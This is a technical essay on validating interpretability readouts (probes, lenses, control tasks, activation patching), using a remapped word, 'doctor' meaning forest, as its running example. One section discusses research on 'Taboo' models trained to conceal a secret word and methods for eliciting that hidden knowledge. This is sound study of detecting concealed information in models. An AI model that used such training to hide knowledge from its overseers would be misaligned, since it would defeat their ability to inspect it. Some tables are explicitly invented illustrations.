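A readout can separate every usage passage from every control passage and still measure the wrong thing in part. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two scores. Let $T$ be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 otherwise. Let $N$ be 1 if some nuisance is present, meaning another attribute that tends to occur together with the target. The scores are

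$$s_1=T,\qquad s_2=T+\alpha N\quad(0<\alpha<1)$$

In the doctor example, $T$ records whether "doctor" stands for a forest, and $N$ records whether the passage is full of woodland words. With $\alpha=0.5$, $s_2$ is 1 or 1.5 when the mapping is present and 0 or 0.5 when it isn't. Every passage with the mapping still scores above every passage without it, so both scores have a perfect AUROC of 1. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example outranks a random negative one. But adding woodland words such as "moss" and "deer" can raise $s_2$ by 0.5, half as much as adding the mapping does.

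Klein measured this kind of dependence in real probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein edited texts so that only the nuisance changed, then divided the average change in the probe's score by the usual gap in score between the target classes. A value of 0 means no net effect, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target. Klein also made placebo edits, replacing neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much any small edit moves the score.

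The table gives the results for Qwen when the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples. It includes only probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best one.

| Target | Nuisance | AUROC of the best probe | Nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 |
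| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 |

For some of the equally accurate probes, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite verdict. More accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive to such irrelevant changes. The rank correlation between accuracy and this nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

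The training data caused most of the problem. Negation is naturally linked to sentiment in these reviews and first-person wording is not, but the probes came to rely on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. When the target and nuisance were unrelated in the training data, the net effect mostly disappeared, though some of it remained in the restaurant reviews.

Klein also found a simple remedy, choosing the probe that does best on examples where target and nuisance disagree. For surgeons and nurses in Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13. Adding probes with the nuisance directions removed to the candidates lowered it to 0.03 and lowered AUROC by 0.002. The check covers only nuisances that someone has already identified. Language models also wrote most of the edits and judged all of them, and agreement between the judges was only poor to moderate.

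The training data for a decoder of remapped words should therefore include passages set in the woods where "doctor" has its ordinary meaning. It should also include passages where "doctor" means "forest" but few other words relate to woodland, such as "The map shows the doctor in green, and crossing it on foot takes a day." The same examples are useful for testing a readout that needs no training.

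### Can the readout learn the answer by itself?

A trained readout may learn the answers instead of reading them from the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. Because these labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

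A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Their scores on the real task were almost identical, and only the control showed how much the network could memorise. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

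A decoder trained on remapped words could memorise that "doctor" goes with "forest". To check for this, a researcher can give each remapped word a random target, retrain the decoder and see how well it does. Testing on remapped words that were absent from training prevents the decoder from relying on memorised pairs.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that the random control task looks nothing like language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompt-based readout scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success with random labels must come from the probe alone. Since a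 hidden state usually identifies its word, I think selectivity is better treated as a warning about what a readout could have memorised than as a measure of what the state contains.

Newer controls test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The doctor passage allows a similar shortcut because later tokens come after more clues.

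### Models with a known secret word

In all these tests, the researcher knows what the text says but not what the model represents. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, came closer to knowing what the model represents by training a word into it. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. Each version had its own word, such as "smile", which never appeared in its training conversations, so the model had to work out the word from those conversations to give sensible hints.

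The logit lens ranked the right word first in at least one of ten attempts for 35% of the models, and in the top five for 75%. A separate model that saw only the hints guessed the word at least once for 95%. The lens recovered real information about the word, but the separate model did better, just as the text-only baseline did better than Patchscopes.

A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added a useful control. A guessing model was given words that a lens had found either in the model trained with a secret or in the original model without it. Words from the trained model generally helped it guess the secret. In the Taboo setting, words from the original model either didn't help or misled it.

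Taboo models also make false alarms easy to count, because each model's word is a wrong answer for all the others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied this check to a method that describes hidden states in sentences. For most models, the secret word appeared considerably more often in descriptions of that model than in descriptions of the others.

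In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) tested 21 Taboo models by sorting their hidden states into regions of similar vectors. Rumbelow kept the regions that the Taboo model's states reached but the original model's didn't, and labelled each with the closest vocabulary words. In 17 models, at least one region had the secret word among its top four labels. In two more models, whose secret words were "book" and "song", a region had related labels, such as "novels" and "musicians". The method failed for "rock" and "salt" at every layer Rumbelow checked.

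However, Rumbelow found the successful regions by looking for the secret word. A rule limited to the two regions most characteristic of the trained model found the word in 13 of the 21. That is closer to what someone who didn't know the word could achieve, though they would still have up to eight words to choose from.

### From planted concepts to concepts nobody planted

Success on planted concepts carries over to other concepts only if planting leaves the model in a fairly normal state. In an early draft of the follow-up, training the models on the game alone had biased their hidden states towards the secret, which made the readouts unrealistically effective. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. They still warn that a secret acquired more naturally may be spread more widely through the model and harder to read.

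Results also vary a lot between concepts. In 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma 3 27B detected 55 injected concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. The concepts it detected most often tended to be concrete and distinctive, such as garlic and thunderstorms. Those it never detected included abstractions such as irony, but also pillows and mirrors. A validation set of concrete, distinctive concepts could therefore greatly overstate how well a readout works on other concepts.

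A planted concept may not be active in every state. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a Taboo model can decline a direct question without using its word internally, so a readout that finds nothing may be correct. But a readout can also miss a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained decoders on states from Taboo models and found that the decoders could fail to name the secret word even though probes could still recover it from inside them.

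The gap is even wider for remapped words. A Taboo model learns its word over many training examples, while a model reading the doctor passage has to pick up the new meaning from a few sentences, despite the word's strong ordinary meaning. Passages written for validation are closer to the target case, but they tend to contain clear clues.

Real documents with a glossary of in-house terms would make a harder test. The researcher would remove the glossary, exclude terms the model may have learned in training, such as "thread" in computing, and run the readout on the rest, using the glossary definitions as the answers. If the hit rate were much lower than on the passages written for the test, the false-alarm rate were the same, and human readers could still work out the terms, then the planted examples were too easy.

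## How does task behaviour test whether a concept mapping is real?

A downstream task tests whether the model uses the concept for anything besides naming it, which a readout may not show even if it passes all these checks. If "doctor" now means a forest to the model, the model should answer that the doctor could burn for days, even though the passage never mentions fire.

### Questions whose answers change with the meaning

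A good task question has a different answer depending on whether the doctor is a forest or a physician, and it mentions neither word. "Can a doctor catch fire and burn for days?" nearly works, but a model could read it as a general question about physicians. Asking about "the doctor" instead refers the model to the doctor in the passage.

| Question | If the doctor is a forest | If the doctor is a physician |
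|---|---|---|
| Can the doctor catch fire and burn for days? | Yes | No |
| Could two hikers lose each other inside the doctor? | Yes | No |
| Can the doctor sign a letter? | No | Yes |
| Does the doctor wear gloves in winter? | No | Yes |

For each meaning, the correct answer is "yes" to two questions and "no" to the other two, so a model that always says "yes" gets half of them right. A model that guesses at random gets all four right about 6% of the time.

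A question tests the mapping only if the passage doesn't contain the answer. "Do deer sleep in the doctor?" is a poor question because the model can copy the answer from the sentence about the deer. The model also needs the relevant knowledge, which the researcher can check by asking the same questions about "the forest" and "the physician". If the model answers that forests can't burn for days, its answer about the doctor isn't evidence for or against the mapping.

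A model with only a vague idea of some outdoor place would pass these four questions, because a village can also burn for days and hikers can lose each other in a large park. Distinguishing a forest from an orchard or a park takes questions whose answers differ between those places, just as a forced choice needs close distractors.

Translation is another possible task. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models a new meaning for a familiar word and had them translate a sentence containing it. The translations followed the new meaning in 75% of cases. Models often followed it even when the prompt told them to ignore it, so success doesn't show that the model treats the mapping as correct. Translation is also closer to naming than the fire question is, since a model that translates "doctor" into French as "forêt" has named the target in another language.

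### Separate copies of the passage

The readout and each task question need separate conversations, each containing the passage but no earlier questions or answers. If the model names the referent first, the word "forest" is already in its context when it reaches the fire question, and it can answer from that word without using the passage. If the fire question comes first, it makes "forest" a more likely name.

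Even a question that doesn't name the target can disturb the mapping. When Goworek and Dubossarsky told a model to read "mouse" as "letter", a later sentence about a mouse eating crumbs weakened the definition's effect but didn't reverse it. "Can the doctor sign a letter?" could similarly weaken the mapping for the next question, because it puts "doctor" where a physician would normally appear.

The readout and the task start from the same hidden states even when they use separate copies of the passage, because a question after the passage can't change the hidden states within it.

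The task needs the same control contexts as the readout, because the woodland words alone could make the model say that the doctor can burn for days. The test is how much more often the answers fit the forest after the usage version than after the controls. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) makes a similar comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and two other recent models answered multiple-choice questions about redefined, invented and ordinary words, first without the definition and then with it.

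### Are named concepts used more often?

Suppose a researcher writes 200 passages, each with a different word pair. A concept counts as named if the model gives an accepted word for it, and as used if the model answers all four task questions according to the new meaning. The next two tables use invented counts.

| | Used | Not used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 62 | 48 | 56% |
| Not named | 28 | 62 | 31% |

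The model uses the concept 1.8 times as often when it can name it, a difference of 25 percentage points. But some passages have much clearer clues than others, and clear clues make the concept easier both to name and to use, so this difference doesn't show that naming and use come from one representation. The result changes when the same 200 passages are divided by the strength of their clues.

| Clues in the passage | Share used when named | Share used when not named |
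|---|---|---|
| Strong | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Weak | 6 of 30 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |

Naming makes no difference within either group. The overall link arose because 80 of the 110 concepts the model named came from passages with strong clues, compared with 20 of the 90 it did not name.

The measure of strength has to come from outside the model, such as the share of human readers who identify the referent. The model's own log-probability for "forest" is another readout of the same concept, so holding it constant could remove the link the researcher is looking for.

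Naming and use could still depend on the same representation even if the link between them vanishes in this way. If the clues fully determine how well the model represents the concept, passages with equally strong clues produce equally good representations, and any remaining correlation between naming and use is due to chance. The sample may also be too small to detect a moderate link, since the 95% interval for the two groups combined extends about 14 points on either side of zero.

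A link between the mapping and task behaviour is not conclusive evidence that the mapping is real, because the items may differ in other ways, such as how common the target word is. Wang's regression on interference controlled for many such differences and clustered the errors by item, because results from the same item are not independent. Controls don't always shrink a relationship. In this regression, they raised the estimate from 0.086 to 0.114 units of extra interference per unit of preference for the distractor.

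Researchers can also vary the strength of the context while keeping the word pair the same. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, changing "means" to "may mean" lowered use of the supplied meaning from 75% to 57%, with drops of 9 to 33 points in individual models. Keeping the word pair fixed removes differences between words, but the change in wording could separately affect which meaning a model names and which it uses.

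### Four patterns of results

The next table assumes that the researcher has run the controls and ruled out the topic of the passage as an explanation.

| Result | Explanations that remain | What would help separate them |
|---|---|---|
| All readouts and the task succeed | The model linked "doctor" to a forest while reading and used the link later, or it worked out the referent again for each question | Changing the states at "doctor" while the text stays the same |
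| Only forced choice succeeds | The list supplied the concept, or the model has a coarse idea that is enough to reject the distractors | Closer distractors, and task questions that need only a coarse idea |
| Patchscopes succeeds and the task fails | The state contains the concept but the model doesn't use it, the layers above the insertion worked it out, or the task is too hard for other reasons | The same task with "forest" in place of "doctor", and a lens reading of the same state |
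| The task succeeds and naming fails | The model uses the concept but can't find the word, it has only a coarse concept, the scoring rejects a good synonym, or the question prompts an inference that naming doesn't | More detailed task questions, and a synonym list fixed in advance |

In the third pattern, the old meaning may also return when the question mentions "doctor" again. A second reading at that occurrence would show whether the new meaning is still decodable.

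### Learning a map from a list of words

Lepori and colleagues reported the third pattern for words on a hidden grid. Their study builds on *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, in which Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a hidden grid or ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences generated from it. As the text grew, the average hidden states of the words came to form the shape of the grid or ring. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on almost opposite sides by layer 26.

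One of their experiments is closer to the doctor passage because the words were already strongly related. The researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual order remained the strongest pattern in the hidden states, and the new order appeared in weaker directions. With enough text, the model still predicted the next day according to the new order. A new meaning can therefore guide predictions without displacing the old one.

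Lepori and colleagues asked whether models could use such a map for anything else. They tested Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion) on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The text was a random walk for grids and a series of randomly chosen pairs of neighbours for lines.

They measured the map in two ways after averaging each word's hidden states over a recent stretch of text. Normalised Dirichlet energy compares the squared distances between neighbours with those between all pairs of words:

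$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A lower energy means neighbours have more similar states. Suppose three words stand in a line and their states are single numbers (again invented). States of 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of 2/6, or 0.33, while states of 0, 2 and 1 give 5/6, or 0.83. The second measure correlates the distance between two words' states with the number of steps between the words on the map.

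Both measures generally improved with more text, though in some cases the map formed early and then degraded. For each model and layout, Lepori and colleagues chose the text length with the highest distance correlation, so the tasks began with the clearest map they had found.

### Using the map

The first task was to continue the sequence with any valid neighbour. The models did this reliably when the sequence was in their own unfinished reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply. The maps were about equally clear in both conditions, if anything slightly clearer in the user's message, so a worse map can't explain the failure. Extending the text to 1,500 steps didn't help.

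The second task was the rule task described earlier, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modeling. Its rules were one step and two steps along the map. The larger grid also had a third rule, two steps down and one across. There were usually ten examples, and each test used 1,000 different assignments of words to positions.

The open-weight models performed poorly overall. Their best grid results, the roughly 40% mentioned earlier, came on the 16-word grid under both the one-step and two-step rules. Picking a random neighbour from the text scores 33% on that grid under the one-step rule and would score 52% to 53% on the lines.

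That strategy always fails on the two-step rule, so 40% looks better there, but this rule has its own shortcut. The prompt for the 16-word grid contained six examples, which used 12 different words. The four remaining words included the question and the answer, so guessing among the three that weren't the question would be right a third of the time. The paper gives a baseline only for the one-step rules.

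The test with explicit coordinates showed that the rules were not the main obstacle. The researchers also measured the hidden states of the same words inside the examples and found the map less clear there than in the random walk, so the new meanings had not fully carried over to the examples, where the model needed them. They then added complete worked tasks to the prompt, in case the model was failing to relate the examples to the walk, but performance remained poor.

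Lepori and colleagues then gave the rule task to four commercial reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Several did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt spelled out the grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a random walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but descriptions that put the words in the wrong cells still counted as correct. Hints about the size of the grid raised accuracy on the rule task but did not make it perfect.

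Written reasoning had no consistent effect. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often worsened its performance, while removing reasoning entirely sometimes improved Flash's performance a great deal. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show what later systems can do with the same maps.

### Was there a map to use?

The models may never have had a map in any useful sense. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply to Park and colleagues, proposes that Llama-3.1-8B solved the original task by repeating pairs. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, certain attention heads make "bird" more probable after the next "apple". In a random walk, every repeated pair is a valid step, so the model can predict neighbours without representing the shape of the grid.

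Switching off the four heads most typical of this behaviour cut accuracy from about 90% to 60%, and switching off 32 cut it to about 40%. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it near 85%. The grid shape in the hidden states could be a by-product of heads that mix each word's state with that of the word before it, which is always its neighbour on the grid. In the reply's illustration, adding to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours' vectors produced a clear grid. The reply says this simple model doesn't explain why the grid in the real hidden states appears only late in the text.

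Copying would also explain the contrast in Lepori and colleagues' first task. The heads match the current token to its earlier occurrences. In the model's own reply, that token is the last word of the walk, but at the start of a new reply it is a formatting marker that never appeared in the walk. On this account, the visible grid was a trace of how the models had processed the text, not knowledge that they failed to apply.

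Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the hidden states, in separate sets of directions, whereas they would expect pure copying to produce a single blend. Moving a final hidden state from a run on one layout into a run on the other also raised the scores of neighbours that the second text had never shown. However, those neighbours had very likely occurred in the first text, so the moved state may already have contained a copied answer.

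This dispute matters for the doctor passage because a readout can find the right structure even when that structure is only a side effect of the model reading the text. Moss and deer could likewise leave traces in the state at "doctor" just because they appear nearby.

### When models do use an unnamed concept

Models do better when they already know the unnamed concept. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) gave models lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," where the next word should be "Beijing". The answer depends on the country, which the prompt never names. With 20 examples, Gemma 2 27B reached high accuracy.

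High accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used the country as an intermediate step, since it might link cities directly to capitals. The researchers therefore took the output of a few attention heads from a prompt that paired universities with calling codes, and inserted it into a prompt that paired cities with capitals. In the paper's 2025 version, the capital of the country from the first prompt became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time, so the heads carried information about the country that was usable in both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a much weaker and noisier form of this mechanism.

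*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy at naming an object from a description rose from 75% with one solved example to 88% with 24. Removing a set of directions shared by the middle and late layers lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than one unit at the most affected layers. This is good evidence that the model uses those directions, but because the main task is naming, it can't show whether a model that names a concept also uses it for something else.

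The doctor passage lies between these cases and the grid. The model has already learned what forests are like, so it only has to connect "doctor" with "forest" to infer that the doctor can burn. Prior learning doesn't help in this way with a word on the grid, because the word's new meaning is only its position. Failures on the grid may therefore overstate how hard it is to use a remapped word. But neither Hong and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues gave a familiar word a new meaning, whereas in the doctor passage the new meaning has to override a strong old one.

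### Does the task create the mapping it tests for?

A task question may have the same flaw as a readout question, since the model may work out the referent only when it reads the question. Asking whether the doctor could burn for days may help the model do this, because people rarely ask this about a physician. In the translation study, models adopted the supplied meaning in 86% of cases when the sentence to be translated fitted that meaning, about 22 percentage points more than when the sentence fitted the ordinary meaning.

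How much this objection matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a model will reliably follow a contract's definition of "vehicle" doesn't need to know when the model works out the meaning. But no amount of success on the task can show what the hidden state at "doctor" contained before the question.

The objection is much weaker for failures. If the passage is still available and the model answers the fire question as though it were about a physician, it has neither used a stored meaning nor worked one out again. The same applies to the grids, where the models failed even though they could look back at the whole walk. Having the text in view doesn't guarantee success, so success still tells us something about what the model can do with the passage.

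Some designs make a fresh inference less likely. The researcher can require an immediate one-word answer, which prevents the model from writing out an inference, although it can still make one within its layers. Questions should also sound equally odd under both meanings. The researcher can instead drop the question and compare the log-probabilities of two continuations, such as "By Thursday the doctor was still smouldering" and "By Thursday the doctor was still seeing patients". The model then processes each continuation as more of the same text. This comparison also needs the control passages.

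In all of these designs, the model can still attend back to the clues. To find out whether the answer depends on the state the model stored at "doctor", a researcher has to change that state and leave the text unchanged.

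## Do interventions show that the readable concept drives the answer?

A researcher can replace the hidden state at "doctor" with one from a donor run, where the same model reads a passage that uses "doctor" to mean a river. Suppose the model then answers that a boat can travel along the doctor, even though its prompt still describes a forest. The replaced state must have influenced that answer, because nothing else changed. Applying a lens to the patched run shows whether the readout changed along with the answer.

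### Exchanging the state at "doctor"

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that tell a model to avoid a word, measures the effect of patching a single layer as the change in an answer's probability:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

As a check on the code, the study also confirms that patching nothing reproduces the original probability exactly.

Patching a state from the river passage into the doctor passage should change the answer to "Can the doctor catch fire and burn for days?" from yes to no, and the answer to "Can a boat travel along the doctor?" from no to yes. Asking both questions shows whether the patch only makes the model say "no" more often. Other controls vary the edit itself.

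| Edit | Expected answers if the state carries the meaning | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector of the same size at "doctor" | Still fit the forest | Any large disturbance changes the answer |
| The river state at a neighbouring word, such as "whole" | Still fit the forest | The vector works anywhere in the text |
| A state from an unrelated passage at "doctor" | Don't shift towards the river | The patch erases the forest and the model guesses |
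| A "doctor" state from another forest passage | Still fit the forest | The exchange itself does damage |

The moss and the deer remain in the text, and the model can attend to them when it reads the question. These original clues can therefore counteract the effect of a new state at "doctor" on the answer.

### When the readout moves and the answer doesn't

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) measured the readout and the answer on the same patched runs. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contained a table that paired four languages with letters, such as "Japanese" with "K", followed by a short passage in one of those languages. The model had to give the letter for the passage's language, so it needed to recognise the language without naming it.

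The donor prompt had a passage in another language and its own table. If a patch transfers the donor's language, the model should look up that language in the original table and answer with one particular wrong letter. That letter usually differs from the donor's own answer, so copying the donor's answer would rarely count as a success.

At layer 39 of 64, Mazaheri replaced either the whole hidden state (the residual stream) or only what attention adds to it, then used a Jacobian lens to measure how highly the model ranked the name of the donor's language. Both patches raised the name's rank by similar amounts, about 1.8 orders of magnitude for the hidden state and 1.6 to 1.7 for the attention output. But the hidden-state patch made the model select the predicted letter in 29 of 80 pairs, while the attention patch did so in only 1. Patching a single attention head raised the rank about as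 much but never made the model select the predicted letter.

A patch can raise the predicted letter's score without changing which letter the model selects, so Mazaheri also measured how much each patch raised that score relative to the scores of letters that belonged to neither language. The hidden-state patch raised this margin by 2.56, while the attention and single-head patches raised it by only 0.35 to 0.44. The attention patch influenced the answer, but far less than its effect on the readout would suggest.

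Across individual trials, the shift in the readout and the shift in the margin correlated at only 0.08 to 0.27. This comparison used one assignment of donors, so the exact ratio could differ with another. It is still strong evidence against using the size of a readout shift to measure how much the model relies on a concept. For the doctor passage, a patch that moves "forest" far down a lens ranking could have almost no effect on how the model answers the fire question.

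Mazaheri removed information from the layer-39 states near the end of the prompt by replacing them with their average over other prompts of the same kind. Accuracy at naming the language fell from 98% to 38%, but accuracy at giving the letter fell only from 96% to 84%. Accuracy at saying whether the passage contained a question mark rose by 8 points, so the edit had not simply broken the model. A readout that asks for a name may therefore overstate how much another task depends on the same state.

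### Transferring a concept or breaking the computation

The effect of the hidden-state patch also depends on the layer. The table shows results for 150 pairs, with ranges over three donor assignments. The middle column is the share of the predicted letter minus the average share of the two unrelated letters.

| Layer | Predicted letter minus unrelated letters | Original answer kept |
|---|---|---|
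| 24–33 | No reliable effect | 91–93% |
| 36 | 7–11 points | 81% |
| 39 | 30–40 points | 55% |
| 42 | 32–38 points | 53% |
| 45 | 23–34 points | 45% |
| 48–57 | 14–32 points | 17–21% |

The subtraction matters because a patch that made the model pick at random among the four letters would produce the predicted letter 25% of the time. This would look like a large effect compared with the unpatched run, where that letter was rare. Mazaheri reports six false positives from an earlier analysis that used the unpatched run as the baseline.

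The figures in the last column imply that at layer 39, each unrelated letter received about 3% of the answers, so the patch mostly moved answers to the predicted letter. From layer 48 onwards, each unrelated letter received roughly 20%, which means the patch also destroyed much of the original computation. Reporting only the difference between the letters would hide this problem.

### Weekdays in a new order

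David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, report a much cleaner result for familiar words with a new order. They gave the model a scrambled calendar and asked questions such as what comes one step after Monday. They then replaced the state at "Monday" with the state at another day, such as Friday, from the same context. If the model used the replacement, it should name the day after Friday in the scrambled calendar.

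In all 84 trials on Gemma-4 31B (42 ordered pairs of days in each of two scrambled calendars), patching in a different day made the model answer with the day that follows it in the scrambled order. With the usual calendar in the prompt, the same kind of patch always produced the next day in the usual order. Random answers would match either prediction 14% of the time. For months, where chance is 8%, the success rates were 100% with the scrambled order and 98% with the usual one.

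A random vector of the same size succeeded only at the chance rate for weekdays. Inserting the right vector one token away from the day worked in early layers, but the success rate fell to chance by about 45% of the network's depth. The early successes suggest that the vector initially acts like the word itself and that the model only later ties it to its position in the question.

The clean result depended on model size. This table gives the success rates for weekdays, each at the layer where it was highest.

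| Model | New order | Usual order | Passes the position control at a deeper layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B | 90% | 0% | No |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 89% | 48% | No |
| Gemma-4 12B | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73% | 100% | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 100% | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The smallest Gemma model's 0% is below chance, but this is possible because a model that ignores the patch and keeps its original answer never scores a success. (Two different days can't have the same next day.)

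David and Fomin conclude that the model computes its answer from a map set by the context. The experiment shows that the model uses the identity of the day in the patched state and follows the order in the prompt, but not that the state contains that order. The prompt lists the calendar, so a model that received "Friday" could find Friday in the list and read off the next day. Without written reasoning, the two large models that David and Fomin tested most closely were also much less accurate when the question required moving several steps, which fits a lookup of neighbouring days. But replacing the number of steps in the question usually changed the larger models' answers accordingly, at least among questions they already answered correctly, so these models could do more than find the next item in a list.

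The same ambiguity would arise if a researcher replaced "doctor" with "violin" in a question about a passage that redefined both words, with "violin" meaning a river. An answer that fits the river would show that the model was now treating the question as one about the violin. To test whether the state at "doctor" carries the new meaning, the donor passage should give the same word a different meaning.

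The two studies also intervened at different points. David and Fomin replaced the word that the question asked about, leaving later layers to apply the new order. Mazaheri replaced states at the end of the prompt, where the model was already assembling an answer and could still recover the original language from the passage. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't show that models use weekdays more reliably than languages.

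### Swapping only the readable part

Replacing a whole state also transfers everything else it contains. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, used a narrower edit that changes only the part of a state along two lens directions. If $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the unit-length directions for the old and new concepts, the edited state is

$$h' = h-(h\cdot d_{\text{old}})\,d_{\text{old}}+s\,|h\cdot d_{\text{old}}|\,d_{\text{new}}$$

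The first subtraction removes the old concept's component, and the last term adds the new concept with strength $s$. In a toy example, the state is (3, 1), where the first entry is for "forest" and the second is for "river". A strength of 1 changes it to (0, 4), and a strength of 4 changes it to (0, 13).

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-3-4B normally answered "Austin", and the Jacobian lens found "Texas" at the word "Dallas". Replacing the Texas direction with the California direction there changed the answer to "Sacramento". At a strength of 4, similar swaps produced the predicted capital in 92% of 40 pairs of US cities and 98% of pairs of cities elsewhere. Random edits never did. The swaps inserted the name of a state or country, not its capital, so the model had to use the inserted concept to reach the predicted answer.

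For the US prompts, exchanging the whole state at the city name had no effect from layer 25 of 34 onward. By then, later tokens already carried the information needed for the answer. Exchanging the state at the last token began to change the answer at the same layer. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff.

"Texas" was readable at both the city and the last token, but swapping it led to the predicted capital almost only at the city. At the last token, the swap worked in at most 8% of US pairs, and in the Dallas example the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the copy at the last token. The evidence suggests this, but a failed edit can't establish it, because the lens direction at that token may mostly affect the next word.

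The lens swaps worked much less well outside factual questions. This table compares them with copying the whole state.

| Task | Lens swap | Random edit of the same size | Copy of the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to its opposite | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The whole-state copies show that the relevant information was present in the last two tasks, but the lens represented the words poorly at their own positions, ranking them only around 200th at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Before using a swap on the doctor passage, a researcher should therefore check that the lens ranks "forest" highly at "doctor" in a layer before the handoff. If it doesn't, a failed swap is stronger evidence about the lens than about the mapping.

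### Similar states, different predictions

Finding little difference between two states can also be misleading. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared words such as "bank" in contexts that gave them different meanings, using GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B.

Cosine distance is 0 when two states point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. For words with unrelated meanings in Qwen, the typical cosine distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. But the predicted next words differed most in the late layers. The other two models showed the same overall pattern.

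These results are compatible because a large shared component can hide a small difference that the rest of the model uses. Suppose two states are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and only the second entry determines whether the next word concerns money or water. Their cosine distance is only about 0.02, but they lead to different topics. Finding that the states at "doctor" in the forest and river passages were close together would therefore not show that they meant the same thing to the model.

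Scott and colleagues then swapped the states between contexts and counted how many of the ten most probable next words matched those of the context the new state came from. For words with unrelated meanings, 23% to 34% matched after swaps in the early layers, 66% to 79% in the middle layers and 95% to 97% in the late layers. They interpret the late-layer result as evidence that the similar-looking states still determine the output.

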